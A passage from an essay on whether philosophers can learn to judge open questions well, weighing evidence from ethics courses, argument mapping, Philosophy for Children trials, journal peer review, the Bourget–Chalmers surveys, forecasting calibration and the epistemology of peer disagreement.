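An ordinary ethics course gives much less of this kind of feedback, but it can still affect how students think. In *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023) followed 137 students in an introductory ethics course and 62 psychology students over a semester. At the start and end, the students gave their views on 12 disputed questions, such as whether it is permissible to eat meat, have an abortion or restrict immigration. They also rated how much each view rested on intuition or emotion, and how much on deliberation or analysis.

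The ethics students changed their views more than the psychology students did. They also reported relying less on intuition, and those who reported the largest drop tended to change their views the most. The psychology students showed no such drop.

It is hard to say whether this was an improvement. The students described their own thinking, and a semester with a teacher who keeps asking for reasons may teach people to describe their views as reasoned. Prinzing and Vazquez analysed other questionnaires from the same study and found that the ethics students' general preference for deliberation had risen, but so had their general preference for intuition. Their openness to evidence had not changed. Even if the students did deliberate more, the 12 questions have no agreed answers, so nobody can tell whether those who changed their minds about meat were moving toward the truth. Schwitzgebel and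 Cushman also found that reflection did not protect philosophers from order effects.

### Argument mapping

Some philosophy teachers train reasoning more directly with *argument maps*, diagrams that show how the claims in an argument support each other. A map of Gettier's argument might have "Smith does not know" at the top and two claims joined together below it: Smith's belief is true only by luck, and a belief that is true only by luck is not knowledge. They are joined because neither supports the conclusion without the other. A student who left one of them out of an essay might not notice, but both student and teacher would see the gap in a diagram.

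In 2007, Claudia Álvarez combined 52 studies of critical thinking among college students. As Prinzing and Vazquez report, she did not find that philosophy courses in general improved critical thinking more than other courses did. But courses that used argument mapping produced substantially larger gains. This fits Bishop and colleagues' finding that the teaching method mattered more than whether the course was in philosophy.

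Later studies of mapping had mixed results. Simon Cullen and three colleagues compared students in a mapping course with students who had wanted to take it but could not get a place. This was a good comparison because both groups were interested in the course. The students who learned mapping improved much more on logic puzzles over the semester, and independent judges gave their final papers higher marks for clarity, structure and understanding of the arguments. In another study, by Christopher Dwyer and two colleagues, students who started with poor critical thinking skills appeared to benefit, but those who started with strong skills got worse. Mapping may hold good students back, but regression to the mean would also raise low scores and lower high ones, so the pattern may have had little to do with mapping.

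Even where the gains are real, the maps may not be the cause. Students usually draw them in groups, and people tend to reason better in groups than alone. Studies that found no benefit are also less likely to have been published, which would make the technique look better than it is.

### Philosophy for children

Researchers have studied philosophy teaching more with children than with university students. In 1969 the American philosopher Matthew Lipman started a programme called Philosophy for Children. In a typical session, a class reads a story or watches a video, then the children suggest questions, choose one and discuss it while the teacher prompts them for reasons, examples and counterexamples. The teacher does not supply the answer, so most of the feedback comes from other children.

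*The Effects of Philosophy for Children on Children's Cognitive Development* (Wei and Chen, 2025) combined 33 studies of such programmes, with 4,568 participants in total. On average, children who took part scored 0.59 standard deviations higher on tests of thinking. The effect was 0.56 for reasoning and 0.66 for critical thinking, but small and not statistically significant for reading comprehension.

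An average effect of 0.59 would be large for a school programme, but it may be too high. Only 4 of the 33 studies assigned children or classes to the programme at random. Larger studies also found smaller effects, by roughly 0.1 standard deviations for every hundred extra participants. This could be because small programmes run better, with more training for each teacher, or because small studies are published only if their results are striking. Wei and Chen ran several checks for missing studies and found little sign of them.

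The largest trials took place in English primary schools. In 2015, Stephen Gorard and two colleagues reported small gains in reading and mathematics from a trial with more than 2,000 pupils, but critics challenged their statistical analysis. In 2021, the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that tests teaching methods, published a larger and more rigorous trial, in which Pippa Lord and her colleagues found no significant effect on attainment.

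The 33 studies do not include this later trial, probably because Wei and Chen accepted only journal articles, conference papers and dissertations, and the foundation published the trial as a report. The trial is evidence against the claim that discussing philosophy makes children better at schoolwork in general, and a reason to be wary of the larger effects in small studies. It does not refute Wei and Chen's result, since children could become better at giving reasons without becoming better at reading or arithmetic.

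### From questions with answers to questions without

Psychologists use the term *transfer* for applying what one has learned in one setting to another, and education researchers have found for decades that it often fails. People who practise mathematics problems get better at mathematics problems, and not necessarily at anything else. Prinzing and Vazquez suggest that philosophy might do better, because philosophers learn a way of thinking that they can apply to almost any subject. The LSAT results give this some support, since most philosophy courses do not consist of LSAT questions. But all the tests in this research have answer keys, so they cannot show whether the gains also reach the questions that philosophers disagree about. (Developers of AI models face a similar uncertainty when they train on problems with checkable answers.)

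Some of the gains almost certainly reach them, since skill in logic should carry over between subjects. The rule about opportunity costs could also be useful in philosophy. One test question described a contract that would lose a company $50,000, and the right response was that this is at most a weak reason not to sign, because every alternative might be worse. Similarly, an absurd consequence is a poor reason to abandon a theory of knowledge if every rival has consequences at least as absurd. Students who had learned the rule from contracts might apply it to theories, though nobody has tested whether they do. Even then, they would only know to compare the theories' faults, and would still have no formula for weighing them.

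There is also reason to doubt that the training itself would work on such questions, because it depends on a teacher who knows that the hard case really is like the easy one. When a student overlooks an opportunity cost, the teacher can ask whether this isn't like the three envelopes, knowing that it is. Suppose an ethics teacher used the same method with the trolley problem. Her students agree that it is wrong to push the hiker in front of the boxcar, but most of them then say that it is fine to flip the switch. She asks whether this isn't like pushing the hiker. Some students would feel caught in an inconsistency and change their answer. But philosophers dispute whether the two actions are alike.

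Bishop and colleagues suspect that their training lasts because students stay committed to a rule they accepted in public. Something similar may happen to people who judge Push first and then judge Switch more harshly, as if to stay consistent with what they just said. In the critical thinking class, wanting to be consistent leads students to the right answer because the teacher has chosen an easy case that everyone gets right. With Push and Switch, a student could restore consistency by changing either answer, and the teacher has no answer key for checking which one is wrong, or whether they conflict at all.

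## Can peer review, criticism and consensus stand in for known answers?

Without known answers to check their views against, philosophers rely on one another for feedback. Referees recommend accepting or rejecting their papers, critics look for flaws in published arguments, and over decades the profession may come to agree on a view. This feedback helps people learn what is true only if it would probably have been different had the view been false. For example, an author would learn nothing from being accepted by a journal that accepts every paper.

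### How a journal decides

*Ergo*, an online philosophy journal, explains its procedure in Ergo's *Peer Review Policy* and, for revised papers, in Ergo's *Peer Review*:

1. The author submits a paper with no name on it.
2. An area editor reads it and makes a decision, with advice from outside referees where appropriate. The editor and referees do not know who the author is, and the author does not know who they are.
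3. The managing editors approve the decision, except in cases such as bias or negligence.
4. If the editor asked for revisions, the author sends a new version. The editor must read it and obtain at least one outside report.
5. The editor then recommends acceptance or rejection, normally within six weeks. A second round of revisions is not an option.

Most papers sent to famous journals never get that far. Daily Nous' *Philosophy’s Journal Problem Captured in One Number?* (2025) reported what had happened by July 1 to the 403 papers that *The Journal of Philosophy* received in the first half of 2025:

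| Outcome | Papers | Average days |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected by the editors without going to referees | 192 | 17 |
| Rejected with comments | 63 | 77 |
| Author asked to revise and resubmit | 9 | 90 |
| Accepted | 1 | 61 |
| Withdrawn, or failed an initial check | 30 | – |
| Still undecided | 108 | – |

The journal had accepted one of 403 papers, but its final acceptance rate could be higher because it could still accept some of the undecided and revised papers. Other journals are less selective. PJIP, a project that collects data on philosophy journals, found an average acceptance rate of 21.1% across 50 of them, though the rate was 1.5% at *Ethics* and 2.2% at *The Philosophical Review*. *The British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* accepted 10% in 2024. It took an average of 13 days to reject a paper without referee reports and 71 days to reject one with them.

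Authors wait two or three months for detailed criticism, and many never get any. The APA's *European Journal of Philosophy*, a page of authors' reports about that journal, covers 228 first verdicts, and 44% of the submissions received comments. Authors chose whether to report, so the true share may differ. Someone who submits three papers a year might get one or two useful sets of comments.

### What referees reward

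In Daily Nous' *The Questions a Referee Should Ask of the Paper They’re Reviewing* (2023), one philosopher advises referees to ask how cogent the central arguments are and whether other experts would share their verdict. Referees should also ask whether a well-informed reader with no opinion would become more or less confident of something after reading the paper, and how likely people are to cite or teach it. These are sensible questions, but a paper could do well on all of them and still have a false conclusion.

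When editors accept a paper, they are not judging that its conclusion is true. A journal can publish a defence of compatibilism in one issue and an attack on it in the next, and both papers may deserve publication. At least one of the two authors is wrong, but neither can tell from the acceptance whether they are. Good papers defending compatibilism would probably still get published even if it were false.

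Referees' comments on particular steps are much more informative than decisions to accept or reject a paper, because the author can check them and a referee has less reason to object to a sound step. A referee who knows the literature may also know of a published counterexample. But an author who only notices which papers get accepted will learn what referees like, including which objections they expect a paper to answer, whose work they expect it to cite, and which conclusions they consider too strange to discuss.

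Referees may also favour one way of doing philosophy. Daily Nous' *Quality Control, Methodological Bias, and Persistent Disagreement in Philosophy* discusses a paper by Joel Katzav and Krist Vaesen, who object to a bias in peer review toward mainstream analytic philosophy. They argue that no approach to philosophy has been shown to answer substantive questions reliably, so there is no good reason to prefer the mainstream's standards. Their objection goes too far for some of those standards, since a valid argument is better than an invalid one in any tradition. It is stronger against disputed standards, such as how much weight to give intuitions about cases.

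### How often referees agree

If referees were good at recognizing quality, two of them would usually agree about a paper. But they would also agree fairly often if they were guessing. When a journal rejects nine papers out of ten, two referees who each reject nine out of ten at random will agree 82% of the time. The Unjournal's *Unjournal data update*, from an organization that commissions evaluations of research, gives the usual correction:

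(p_a − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_a is how often the raters agree and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. The result is 0 if they do no better than chance and 1 if they always agree. In 2010, Lutz Bornmann, Rüdiger Mutz and Hans-Dieter Daniel combined 48 studies of journal referees, mostly in the sciences, and found an average of about 0.17 on this kind of measure.

In 2014 the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about roughly a quarter of them. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with similar results. If each committee accepts 25% of papers, they will agree on 62.5% by chance. Their actual agreement of about 75% was therefore about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement ((0.75 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.33). The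 committees did better than chance, but the outcome for a borderline paper depended heavily on who read it.

Nobody seems to have run such an experiment in philosophy. Lee and Schunn, who surveyed the editors of 25 general philosophy journals and received 17 replies, noted that the vast research on peer review had left philosophy out. Philosophers might agree less than machine learning researchers because they have no experimental results, or they might agree more if they share a clear idea of what a good paper looks like.

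According to Aarhus University's *New article by Brad Wray*, Wray argued in 2025 that critics have put too much emphasis on disagreement between referees and that it is not damning for peer review. An editor may choose one referee who knows the history of a debate and another who can check the formal work, and both can be right about different parts of the paper. This may improve the editor's decision, but it does not help an author who gets one report praising an argument and another calling it hopeless. The author still has to judge which referee is right, which takes the skill that the feedback was supposed to teach.

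Some journals respond to disagreement between referees by requiring unanimity. An anonymous author wrote in the APA's journal survey that the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* publishes only papers that both referees strongly recommend. If the referees decide independently and each strongly recommends half of the good papers, only a quarter of them will get through. Authors then have a reason to avoid anything that might annoy a referee.

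Readers of a published paper also see only the decision of the journal that accepted it. As Daily Nous reports, Jonathan Weisberg, a managing editor of *Ergo*, has pointed out that other journals' referees have probably already read the paper, but their opinions stay hidden. If a mediocre paper has a 10% chance of acceptance at any one journal, trying seven journals gives it about a 52% chance of being accepted by at least one. Publication is therefore only modest evidence that a paper is good, and weaker evidence that its conclusion is true.

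### Surviving criticism

A referee spends perhaps a few days on a paper, but critics can spend decades on an influential argument. If they try hard to refute it and fail, that seems a better reason to trust it than a referee's approval. This is true only if criticism can eliminate bad views, which it sometimes does.

The logical positivists, whose movement began in Vienna in the 1920s, held that a statement has factual meaning only if experience could count for or against it. They used this principle to dismiss much of traditional metaphysics as nonsense. In 1936 the British philosopher A. J. Ayer made the principle precise. He proposed, roughly, that a statement is meaningful if, combined with some other premises, it implies an observation that those premises do not imply alone.

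Isaiah Berlin noticed that any statement could pass this test. A positivist would regard "The Absolute is lazy" as nonsense, but together with the premise "If the Absolute is lazy, this wall is white," it implies that the wall is white. The premise does not imply this on its own, so "The Absolute is lazy" passes. Ayer proposed a stricter version in 1946, and three years later the logician Alonzo Church showed that for any statement, either it or its negation would still pass. By the 1970s Ayer was saying that nearly all of logical positivism was false.

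Criticism worked well here because Ayer's principle was exact enough for a logician to test. The critics also had a strong motive, since the principle implied that many of them were writing nonsense. Ayer could check Berlin's and Church's objections and see that they were right. But Berlin and Church had refuted only particular versions of the principle, and some philosophers still admire the movement. When Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers in 2020 which dead philosophers they identified with, 80 chose Rudolf Carnap, one of its leaders, and 74 chose Plato.

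### Views that return

Critics can also eliminate a view that later seems to have been right. In August 2026 the philosopher Daniel Kaufman complained, in Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, that theories keep returning after philosophers have supposedly refuted them. His example was *functionalism*, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of. Kaufman called it a "dead letter" that excitement about AI had revived. Several readers replied that philosophers had never abandoned functionalism, and the 2020 survey supports them. Two years before ChatGPT appeared, 33% of respondents accepted or leaned toward functionalism about consciousness, more than any rival view.

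A clearer case is *essentialism*, the idea that things have some properties they could not have lacked. Socrates might never have become a philosopher, but perhaps he could not have been a teapot. In 1960 W. V. Quine tried to show that this idea makes no sense. He wrote that mathematicians are necessarily rational but not necessarily two-legged, while cyclists are necessarily two-legged but not necessarily rational. He then asked about someone who is both a mathematician and a cyclist, and concluded that no property is necessary to the person as such, only relative to a description. Many philosophers thought that essentialism was finished.

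Ten years later, Saul Kripke defended essentialism in the lectures that became *Naming and Necessity*, and it became respectable again. He argued that we can ask whether Richard Nixon might have lost the 1968 election, and that the question is about Nixon however we describe him. Defenders of essentialism could also say that Quine's puzzle confuses two claims. Nobody can be a mathematician without being rational, but it does not follow that this particular mathematician could not have been irrational.

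Many philosophers gave up essentialism in response to Quine's criticism, and many later took it up again in response to his critics. One of these changes was a mistake, so people who relied on the response to criticism were misled at one time or the other. A student who asked her teachers in 1965 whether essentialism was defensible would have received a clear answer, and a student who asked in 1985 would probably have received the opposite one.

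### When survival is evidence

An argument's survival counts in its favour only if critics could have found a flaw and had a reason to look for one. For example, suppose that an argument initially has a 50% chance of being sound, and that sound arguments always survive. If critics have a 50% chance per decade of exposing a flawed argument, it will survive three decades only 12.5% of the time, so an argument that has lasted that long is about 89% likely to be sound. If critics have only a 5% chance per decade, three decades of survival raise the probability from 50% to just 54%. The example of essentialism suggests that good views do not always survive, in which case even the 89% figure is too high.

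Most philosophical arguments are closer to the second case, because hardly anyone examines them. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) describes philosophers who spend years trying to publish on narrow questions and then have very few readers. If only twelve people have read a paper, the fact that nobody has refuted it is almost no evidence that it is right.

Even famous views can escape criticism because critics have no reason to look for their flaws. In 1948 Bertrand Russell described a man who looks at a stopped clock just when it happens to show the correct time. Russell used the example to show that a true belief need not be knowledge. If the man also has good reason to trust the clock, his belief is justified as well as true, yet it still seems not to be knowledge. A counterexample to the standard definition of knowledge was therefore in print fifteen years before Gettier's paper, but philosophers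 did not treat it as one.

A general view is also much harder to eliminate than a particular argument for it, because its defenders can change it. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), David Chalmers describes how critics attack a view, its defenders find out which premise they have to reject, and a more sophisticated version survives. For example, theists who cannot reconcile God with evil may stop claiming that God is all-powerful. Theism in general then survives whether or not the objection was good. It is more impressive when a claim survives unchanged, as Gettier's claim that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge largely has.

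Criticism of this kind is also slow. Ayer lived to see his principle fail, but many philosophers die before anyone finds the flaw in their work, so they never get to correct their judgment. Later philosophers may still benefit from the criticism.

### What philosophers agree on

If criticism worked well enough, philosophers should gradually come to agree. The best evidence on whether they do is a 2020 survey by Bourget and Chalmers. They invited 7,685 philosophers, and 23% completed it. Those who responded may differ from those who didn't, but correcting for gender and area of specialization changed relatively few results by more than three percentage points.

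Some views have large majorities. About 80% of respondents accepted or leaned toward the view that there is an external world we can know about, and 72% toward scientific realism, roughly the view that successful scientific theories are true descriptions of the world. Among those who answered more specific moral questions, 82% thought abortion in the first trimester permissible and 75% thought capital punishment impermissible. Philosophers are more divided on other questions. On the mind, 52% favoured physicalism (everything mental is physical) and 32% opposed it. None of the three main theories in ethics attracted more than 37%, even though respondents could choose more than one.

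At least these percentages do not depend much on the order of the questions. Bourget and Chalmers again found that order mattered for the trolley cases, but they found no reliable effect for nine other pairs of related questions. Trolley cases may be unusually sensitive to order, which is a reason to be careful about generalizing from experiments on them.

### Changes since 2009

Thirty of the questions were also asked in a 2009 survey. The table compares the answers from similar departments in both years, and then the answers from people who took part both times. Each figure is the percentage of all respondents who chose only that view.

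| View | Similar departments, 2009 → 2020 | Same people, 2009 → 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Some knowledge does not depend on experience | 71 → 75 | 74 → 72 |
| God does not exist | 73 → 74 | 79 → 77 |
| Compatibilism about free will | 59 → 63 | 61 → 62 |
| The mind is physical | 57 → 57 | 61 → 59 |
| There are objective moral facts | 56 → 60 | 55 → 56 |
| One should flip the switch | 68 → 66 | 75 → 67 |

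These changes are small for eleven years of argument. After adjusting for an increase in "other" answers, the biggest was a 7.5-point swing away from the view that the standard for "knowing" something is the same in every conversation. Among people who answered twice, most swings were under 2 points. Bourget and Chalmers take this to support the common impression that philosophers rarely change their minds, but the evidence is not conclusive because a swing measures only the change in the overall balance. If ten people became physicalists and ten others stopped being physicalists, the swing would be zero.

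The first row shows that the profession's view can shift without anyone being persuaded. Support for the view that some knowledge does not depend on experience rose across departments but fell slightly among the people who answered twice. Bourget and Chalmers attribute much of this kind of difference to younger philosophers who did not take the first survey. If departments hire people with a certain view as others retire, support for it will grow even without a new argument for it.

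### Should specialists count for more?

People usually trust specialists more than other philosophers, so one might look at specialists' views instead of the overall result. The two groups differ most in the philosophy of religion, where 78% of specialists who chose a side believe in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Specialists in decision theory, aesthetics and metaphysics also differ from their colleagues on some questions in their fields, but by less.

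Philosophers who study the arguments about God carefully may find them convincing, or people who already believe in God may be more likely to choose the subject. Bourget and Chalmers point out that their data cannot separate these explanations or show whether specialists are closer to the truth. In *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, De Cruz (2018) asked philosophers of religion about the role of upbringing and education in their work, because people often suspect that these influences distort the field. A better test would follow students from before they chose a specialization, as Prinzing and Vazquez did with philosophy majors, and see whose beliefs changed afterwards.

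### Chalmers on the lack of convergence

Chalmers accepts that philosophy makes progress, but argues that it has made less than one would hope. His thesis is that there has not been *large collective convergence to the truth on the big questions*, such as how the mind relates to the body or whether we have free will. He defines convergence as an increase in agreement over a period, and counts it as large if it matches convergence in mathematics and the natural sciences over the same period. The big questions are those that philosophers regarded as big at the start of the period, since a question that everyone now agrees on will no longer seem big.

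His argument has two premises:

1. There has not been large collective convergence on the big questions of philosophy.
2. If there has not been large convergence on them, there has not been large convergence to the truth on them.

The second premise could fail if scientists had converged on falsehoods while philosophers converged a little on truths, but that is unlikely. In support of the first premise, Chalmers points out that no view had 60% support on 23 of the 30 questions in the 2009 survey. He also compares the 23 problems that David Hilbert set for mathematicians in 1900 with the problems in Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). About ten of Hilbert's problems have been clearly solved and seven partly solved, while none of Russell's has led to universal agreement and almost none has come close. This comparison is a little unfair, since Hilbert was choosing problems for researchers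 to solve and Russell was writing an introduction for the general public. Still, it is hard to think of a list of big philosophical questions from 1912 that has been resolved to a similar extent as Hilbert's.

Chalmers thinks philosophers disagree mainly because their arguments nearly always have a premise that opponents can reject without giving up much else they believe. Mathematicians start from axioms and scientists from observations that almost everybody accepts. Philosophers can use those too, but they need further premises to reach a conclusion about, say, free will, and these are usually as controversial as the conclusion. Arguments against a particular theory produce agreement more often, because one convincing counterexample may be enough to refute it. That is why philosophers agree that Gettier refuted a definition of knowledge, though they still disagree about what knowledge is.

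### Is progress hidden by the way we count?

Optimists reply that this way of counting leaves out philosophy's successes. One reader who replied to Kaufman on Leiter Reports noted that philosophers once asked whether matter is made of atoms and whether the complexity of living things requires a designer. Such questions became part of physics and biology once people knew how to answer them. Only the unanswered questions are still counted as philosophy, so it always seems to have made no progress.

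Chalmers has a good answer to this. We can measure convergence from 1809 or 1909, after physics had separated from philosophy. Psychology, logic and linguistics separated later, but he thinks only a small fraction of the big questions went with them. If the questions left in philosophy are the ones that resist agreement, that explains the lack of convergence without disproving it. Someone learning philosophy today has to judge the questions that remain, so it makes no difference to them that physicists now study questions earlier philosophers asked.

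Another reply is that people confuse topics with questions. An essay on Oxford University Press's blog (2018) gives an example from the philosophy of history. In the 1960s philosophers asked how there could be causes in history, given that causes require strict laws and history has none. Donald Davidson and others answered that question by developing accounts of causation that connect causes and laws more loosely, but philosophers still discuss the topic of causation.

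This seems right, and it is encouraging about questions of that size. Chalmers agrees that philosophers have answered many smaller questions, and says they understand the arguments on the big ones much better than they used to. The disagreement is partly about which questions were big, and nobody surveyed philosophers about that in 1964. A learner can get reliable correction on the smaller questions. But someone who judges those well may not judge free will correctly, because critics had decisive objections on the smaller questions and have none on free will.

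A third reply is that progress may belong to small research communities instead of the whole profession. LSE's *Are Philosophers Absurd?*, which summarizes the 2026 paper, raises this possibility and says that many big questions may, in a sense, already have answers. Chalmers also allows that some individuals or groups may have found the truth without convincing everyone else. But outsiders would have difficulty telling who had found it. Philosophers of religion and philosophers of mind, for example, give opposite answers to the question about God. One community may be right, but both can point to years of careful work. Members of the successful community would have the same difficulty, because unsuccessful ones also agree among themselves.

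Philosophers disagree about how much progress philosophy has made. In the 2020 survey, 42% said a lot, 47% a little and 4% none.

### How many independent opinions are there?

If philosophers do agree by a clear majority, their agreement could be excellent evidence that they are right. The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet showed why in 1785. If 101 judges answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time.

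The result depends on both assumptions. If each judge has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. And if the judges tend to make the same mistakes, adding more of them helps much less. Statisticians can estimate how many independent judges a group is worth from the average correlation between its members:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the correlation. With 101 judges and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number is 101 / (1 + 100 × 0.2), or about 5. A majority of five independent judges who are each right 60% of the time is right only about 68% of the time.

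A correlation of 0.2 is not very high. If one judge is right, the chance that another is right rises from 60% to 68%. But even this correlation limits how much adding judges can help, because the effective number of independent judges can never exceed 1 / r. All 1,785 philosophers who completed the survey would count as about 5 independent judges.

Nobody has measured this correlation for philosophers, and it surely varies between questions, but there are reasons to expect it to be well above zero. Of the respondents who said where they earned their doctorates, about two-thirds named the United States, and 80% of all respondents described themselves as analytic philosophers. These shares are high partly because the survey concentrated on English-speaking countries and on people who publish in English. Still, most of these philosophers read the same famous papers as students and learned the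 same standard verdicts. Many then had to publish in the same journals to get a job. If Katzav and Vaesen are right about bias in peer review, referees help keep out people whose mistakes would be different.

Agreement among people with the same training can be good evidence if the training has made each of them accurate, as it has for doctors who agree about how to set a broken leg. If philosophical training makes each philosopher 90% likely to be right about a question, asking one would be enough, so it hardly matters that they are not independent. But the developmental challenge is a doubt about whether philosophical training makes people accurate, and agreement among those who share it cannot remove that doubt.

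Agreement between people trained in different ways would be better evidence. Suppose five philosophical traditions had developed separately, each equivalent to about 5 independent judges. Together they would be equivalent to about 25 judges, a majority of whom would be right about 85% of the time. The existing surveys cannot provide this test. Bourget and Chalmers left out questions from non-Western traditions because they found it too difficult to think of any that suited multiple choice and were familiar to enough of their respondents.

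## Can anyone be calibrated about questions that never resolve?

A philosopher who cannot find out whether compatibilism is true might still learn how confident to be about it. People are *calibrated* when their stated confidence matches how often they are right. If a calibrated person says "80%" about many claims, about 80% of them are true. Weather forecasters come close to this. Philosophers usually have no outcomes to compare their confidence with, but researchers can still measure some facts about that confidence.

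### Scoring a forecast

In 1950 Glenn Brier proposed a way to score probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, the *Brier score* in its simplest form is:

(p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Suppose it rains on four days out of five, and four people forecast rain as follows.

| Forecast | Score on a rainy day | Score on the dry day | Average |
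|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every day | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% every day | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 80% every day | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 95% on the rainy days, 10% on the dry day | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.004 |

The person who always says 80% is perfectly calibrated and does better than the people who are too cautious or too sure. But the last forecaster does much better than any of them, because she can tell which day will be dry.

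Forecasters also have no reason to exaggerate. Someone who thinks rain is 80% likely can expect a score of 0.16 if she says so, and a worse 0.17 if she says 90%. Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if honest forecasts get the best expected score.

Calibration on its own is easy. Someone who answers every yes-or-no question by tossing a coin, and always claims to be 50% confident, will be right about half the time, whether the questions are about free will or rain. It is harder to be more confident than that and still be calibrated.

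### What forecasters learn from tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for events such as Greece leaving the euro, and the organizers score them once the outcome is known. IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran a large one between 2011 and 2015. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the winner, the Good Judgment Project, trained its forecasters, encouraged them to think rigorously in teams, and put the best of them into elite groups of "superforecasters". The project also developed better ways to combine their forecasts.

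*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 of the project's forecasts, which 2,860 people made over three years. The forecasters were overconfident by only 3 percentage points. An hour of training halved overconfidence over the following year, and training and teamwork together reduced it to 1 point. The political specialists in Tetlock's earlier study had been persistently overconfident, but they had neither such training nor feedback that was prompt and clear.

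The training seems to have mattered more than experience. The project assigned people to it at random, and in each of four years the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 12% better than those of untrained forecasters. People who returned after a year of scored forecasts were not significantly more accurate than newcomers.

The training mainly taught forecasters to ask how often similar events had happened in the past, to average different opinions, to use statistical models where they could, and to watch for common biases. When trained forecasters later recorded which principles they had used, comparison with similar events was most clearly associated with accuracy. Philosophers can't easily make this kind of comparison. A forecaster estimating the chance of a coup can count earlier coups in similar countries, but a philosopher estimating the chance that physicalism is true would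 need a list of similar theories and a record of how many turned out to be true.

Tournaments also need many questions to identify skill. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) defines forecasting skill as consistently strong performance relative to others, measured across many questions so that luck matters less. Nobody has been scored on any of the big questions of philosophy.

### Overconfidence without an answer key

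We can sometimes show that a group is overconfident without knowing the answer. Suppose half of a profession is 80% confident that A is true, and the other half is 80% confident of B, which is incompatible with A. If either A or B is true, only half of the profession is right although everyone was 80% confident, so the group is overconfident by 30 percentage points. If both are false, everyone is wrong and the gap is 80 points.

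When a group is evenly divided between A and B, no answer could make more than half of its members right. If each member is 80% confident in their own answer, the group is overconfident, and bad luck cannot explain it. Bad luck could be the explanation if everyone had been 80% confident of A and A turned out to be false, since this might have been one of the one-in-five cases where a calibrated group is wrong.

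We can use real data in a similar way. In Bourget and Chalmers's 2009 survey, reported in *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (2013), about 39% of respondents accepted or leaned toward Platonism, the view that abstract objects such as numbers exist, and 38% accepted or leaned toward nominalism, which denies this. Of those who took a side, about 45% accepted their view and the rest leaned toward it. The survey did not ask for probabilities, but suppose that accepting a view means being 90% confident of it and leaning means being 65% confident. Their average confidence would then be about 76%. At most 51% of them can be right, so they would be overconfident by at least 25 percentage points.

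The size of the gap depends on those assumed probabilities, but the gap is hard to eliminate. It would disappear only if average confidence were 51% or less, barely above the 50% of a coin toss.

This method does not detect overconfidence when philosophers all agree on something false. It also applies only to questions that divide them. They may be too cautious on questions where they mostly agree, which would make them better calibrated overall than the divisive ones suggest. And the method does not show which people are too confident. In the example of A and B, moving everyone to 50% would improve the average Brier score from 0.34 to 0.25, but it would worsen the scores of those who were right from 0.04 to 0.25.

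### Should equals give way?

A believer in A can therefore reply that she should not change her confidence, because her side has better evidence. Perhaps her opponents have missed an important argument. If so, her side could be right 80% of the time on questions like this one, and only the other side would be overconfident. But her opponents can make the same argument about her side.

David Christensen illustrated this kind of disagreement in 2007 with a restaurant bill. Two friends work out in their heads what each diner owes. They are equally good at arithmetic, but one gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident in their answers. Neither can dismiss the other's answer just because it differs from her own, since the disagreement puts her own calculation in doubt. She needs an independent reason to think that her friend made the mistake. She would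 have one if her friend's answer were $450, more than the whole bill.

Adam Elga defended a similar position, the *equal weight view*, in the same year. Suppose you think that if you and another person disagreed, you would be equally likely to be right. On Elga's view, you should still think so after you find out what the other person believes. If a profession of such equals is evenly divided over a claim, its members should all end up close to 50% confident in it.

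However, Elga thinks this rarely happens in disputes over subjects like abortion, because people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related moral questions too, and so never regarded each other as equally reliable on the subject. This reasoning lets philosophers keep most of their confidence, perhaps too easily. A physicalist and a dualist (someone who thinks the mind is not physical) could each discount the other's judgment because of their other disagreements about consciousness, but those disagreements are part of the same dispute. If both remain 80% confident, the group is still overconfident by 30 points.

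Thomas Kelly objects that the equal weight view ignores how well each person reasoned. Suppose the evidence supports 20% confidence in A. One person judges this correctly, while her equal mistakenly arrives at 80%. If they give each other equal weight, both move to 50%, so the person who was right moves as far as the person who made the mistake. In 2005 Kelly argued that someone who has judged the evidence correctly need not change her view. By 2010 he accepted that a disagreement is itself evidence, but maintained that the original evidence still counts.

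Kelly seems right that good reasoning should make a difference. But his view is hard to use as advice, because a person who misjudged the evidence also thinks she judged it correctly. Able philosophers such as Kelly reject the equal weight view, so the view seems to require its defenders to become less confident of it. Elga replied in 2010 that a rule about disagreement can consistently make an exception for itself.

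### Do a person's opinions fit together?

Checking someone's confidence for coherence requires neither an answer nor an opponent. A person's probabilities are *coherent* if they obey the laws of probability. Someone who gives 60% to compatibilism, 30% to libertarianism and 30% to there being no free will is incoherent, because only one of these can be true and the total is 120%.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that incoherence has a definite cost. For any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set gets a better Brier score whatever the truth is. Suppose a philosopher is 80% confident that the mind is physical and 40% confident that it is not. Changing these to 70% and 30% improves her total score for the two claims:

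| | 80% and 40% | 70% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| The mind is physical | 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 |
| The mind is not physical | 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00 | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |

Coherence also explains how an argument can correct someone's confidence. If two premises together imply a conclusion, and a philosopher is 95% confident of each premise, she should be at least 90% confident of the conclusion. If she finds the conclusion only 50% likely, she has made a mistake somewhere. She could raise her confidence in the conclusion or lower it in a premise, and the laws of probability don't determine which she should do.

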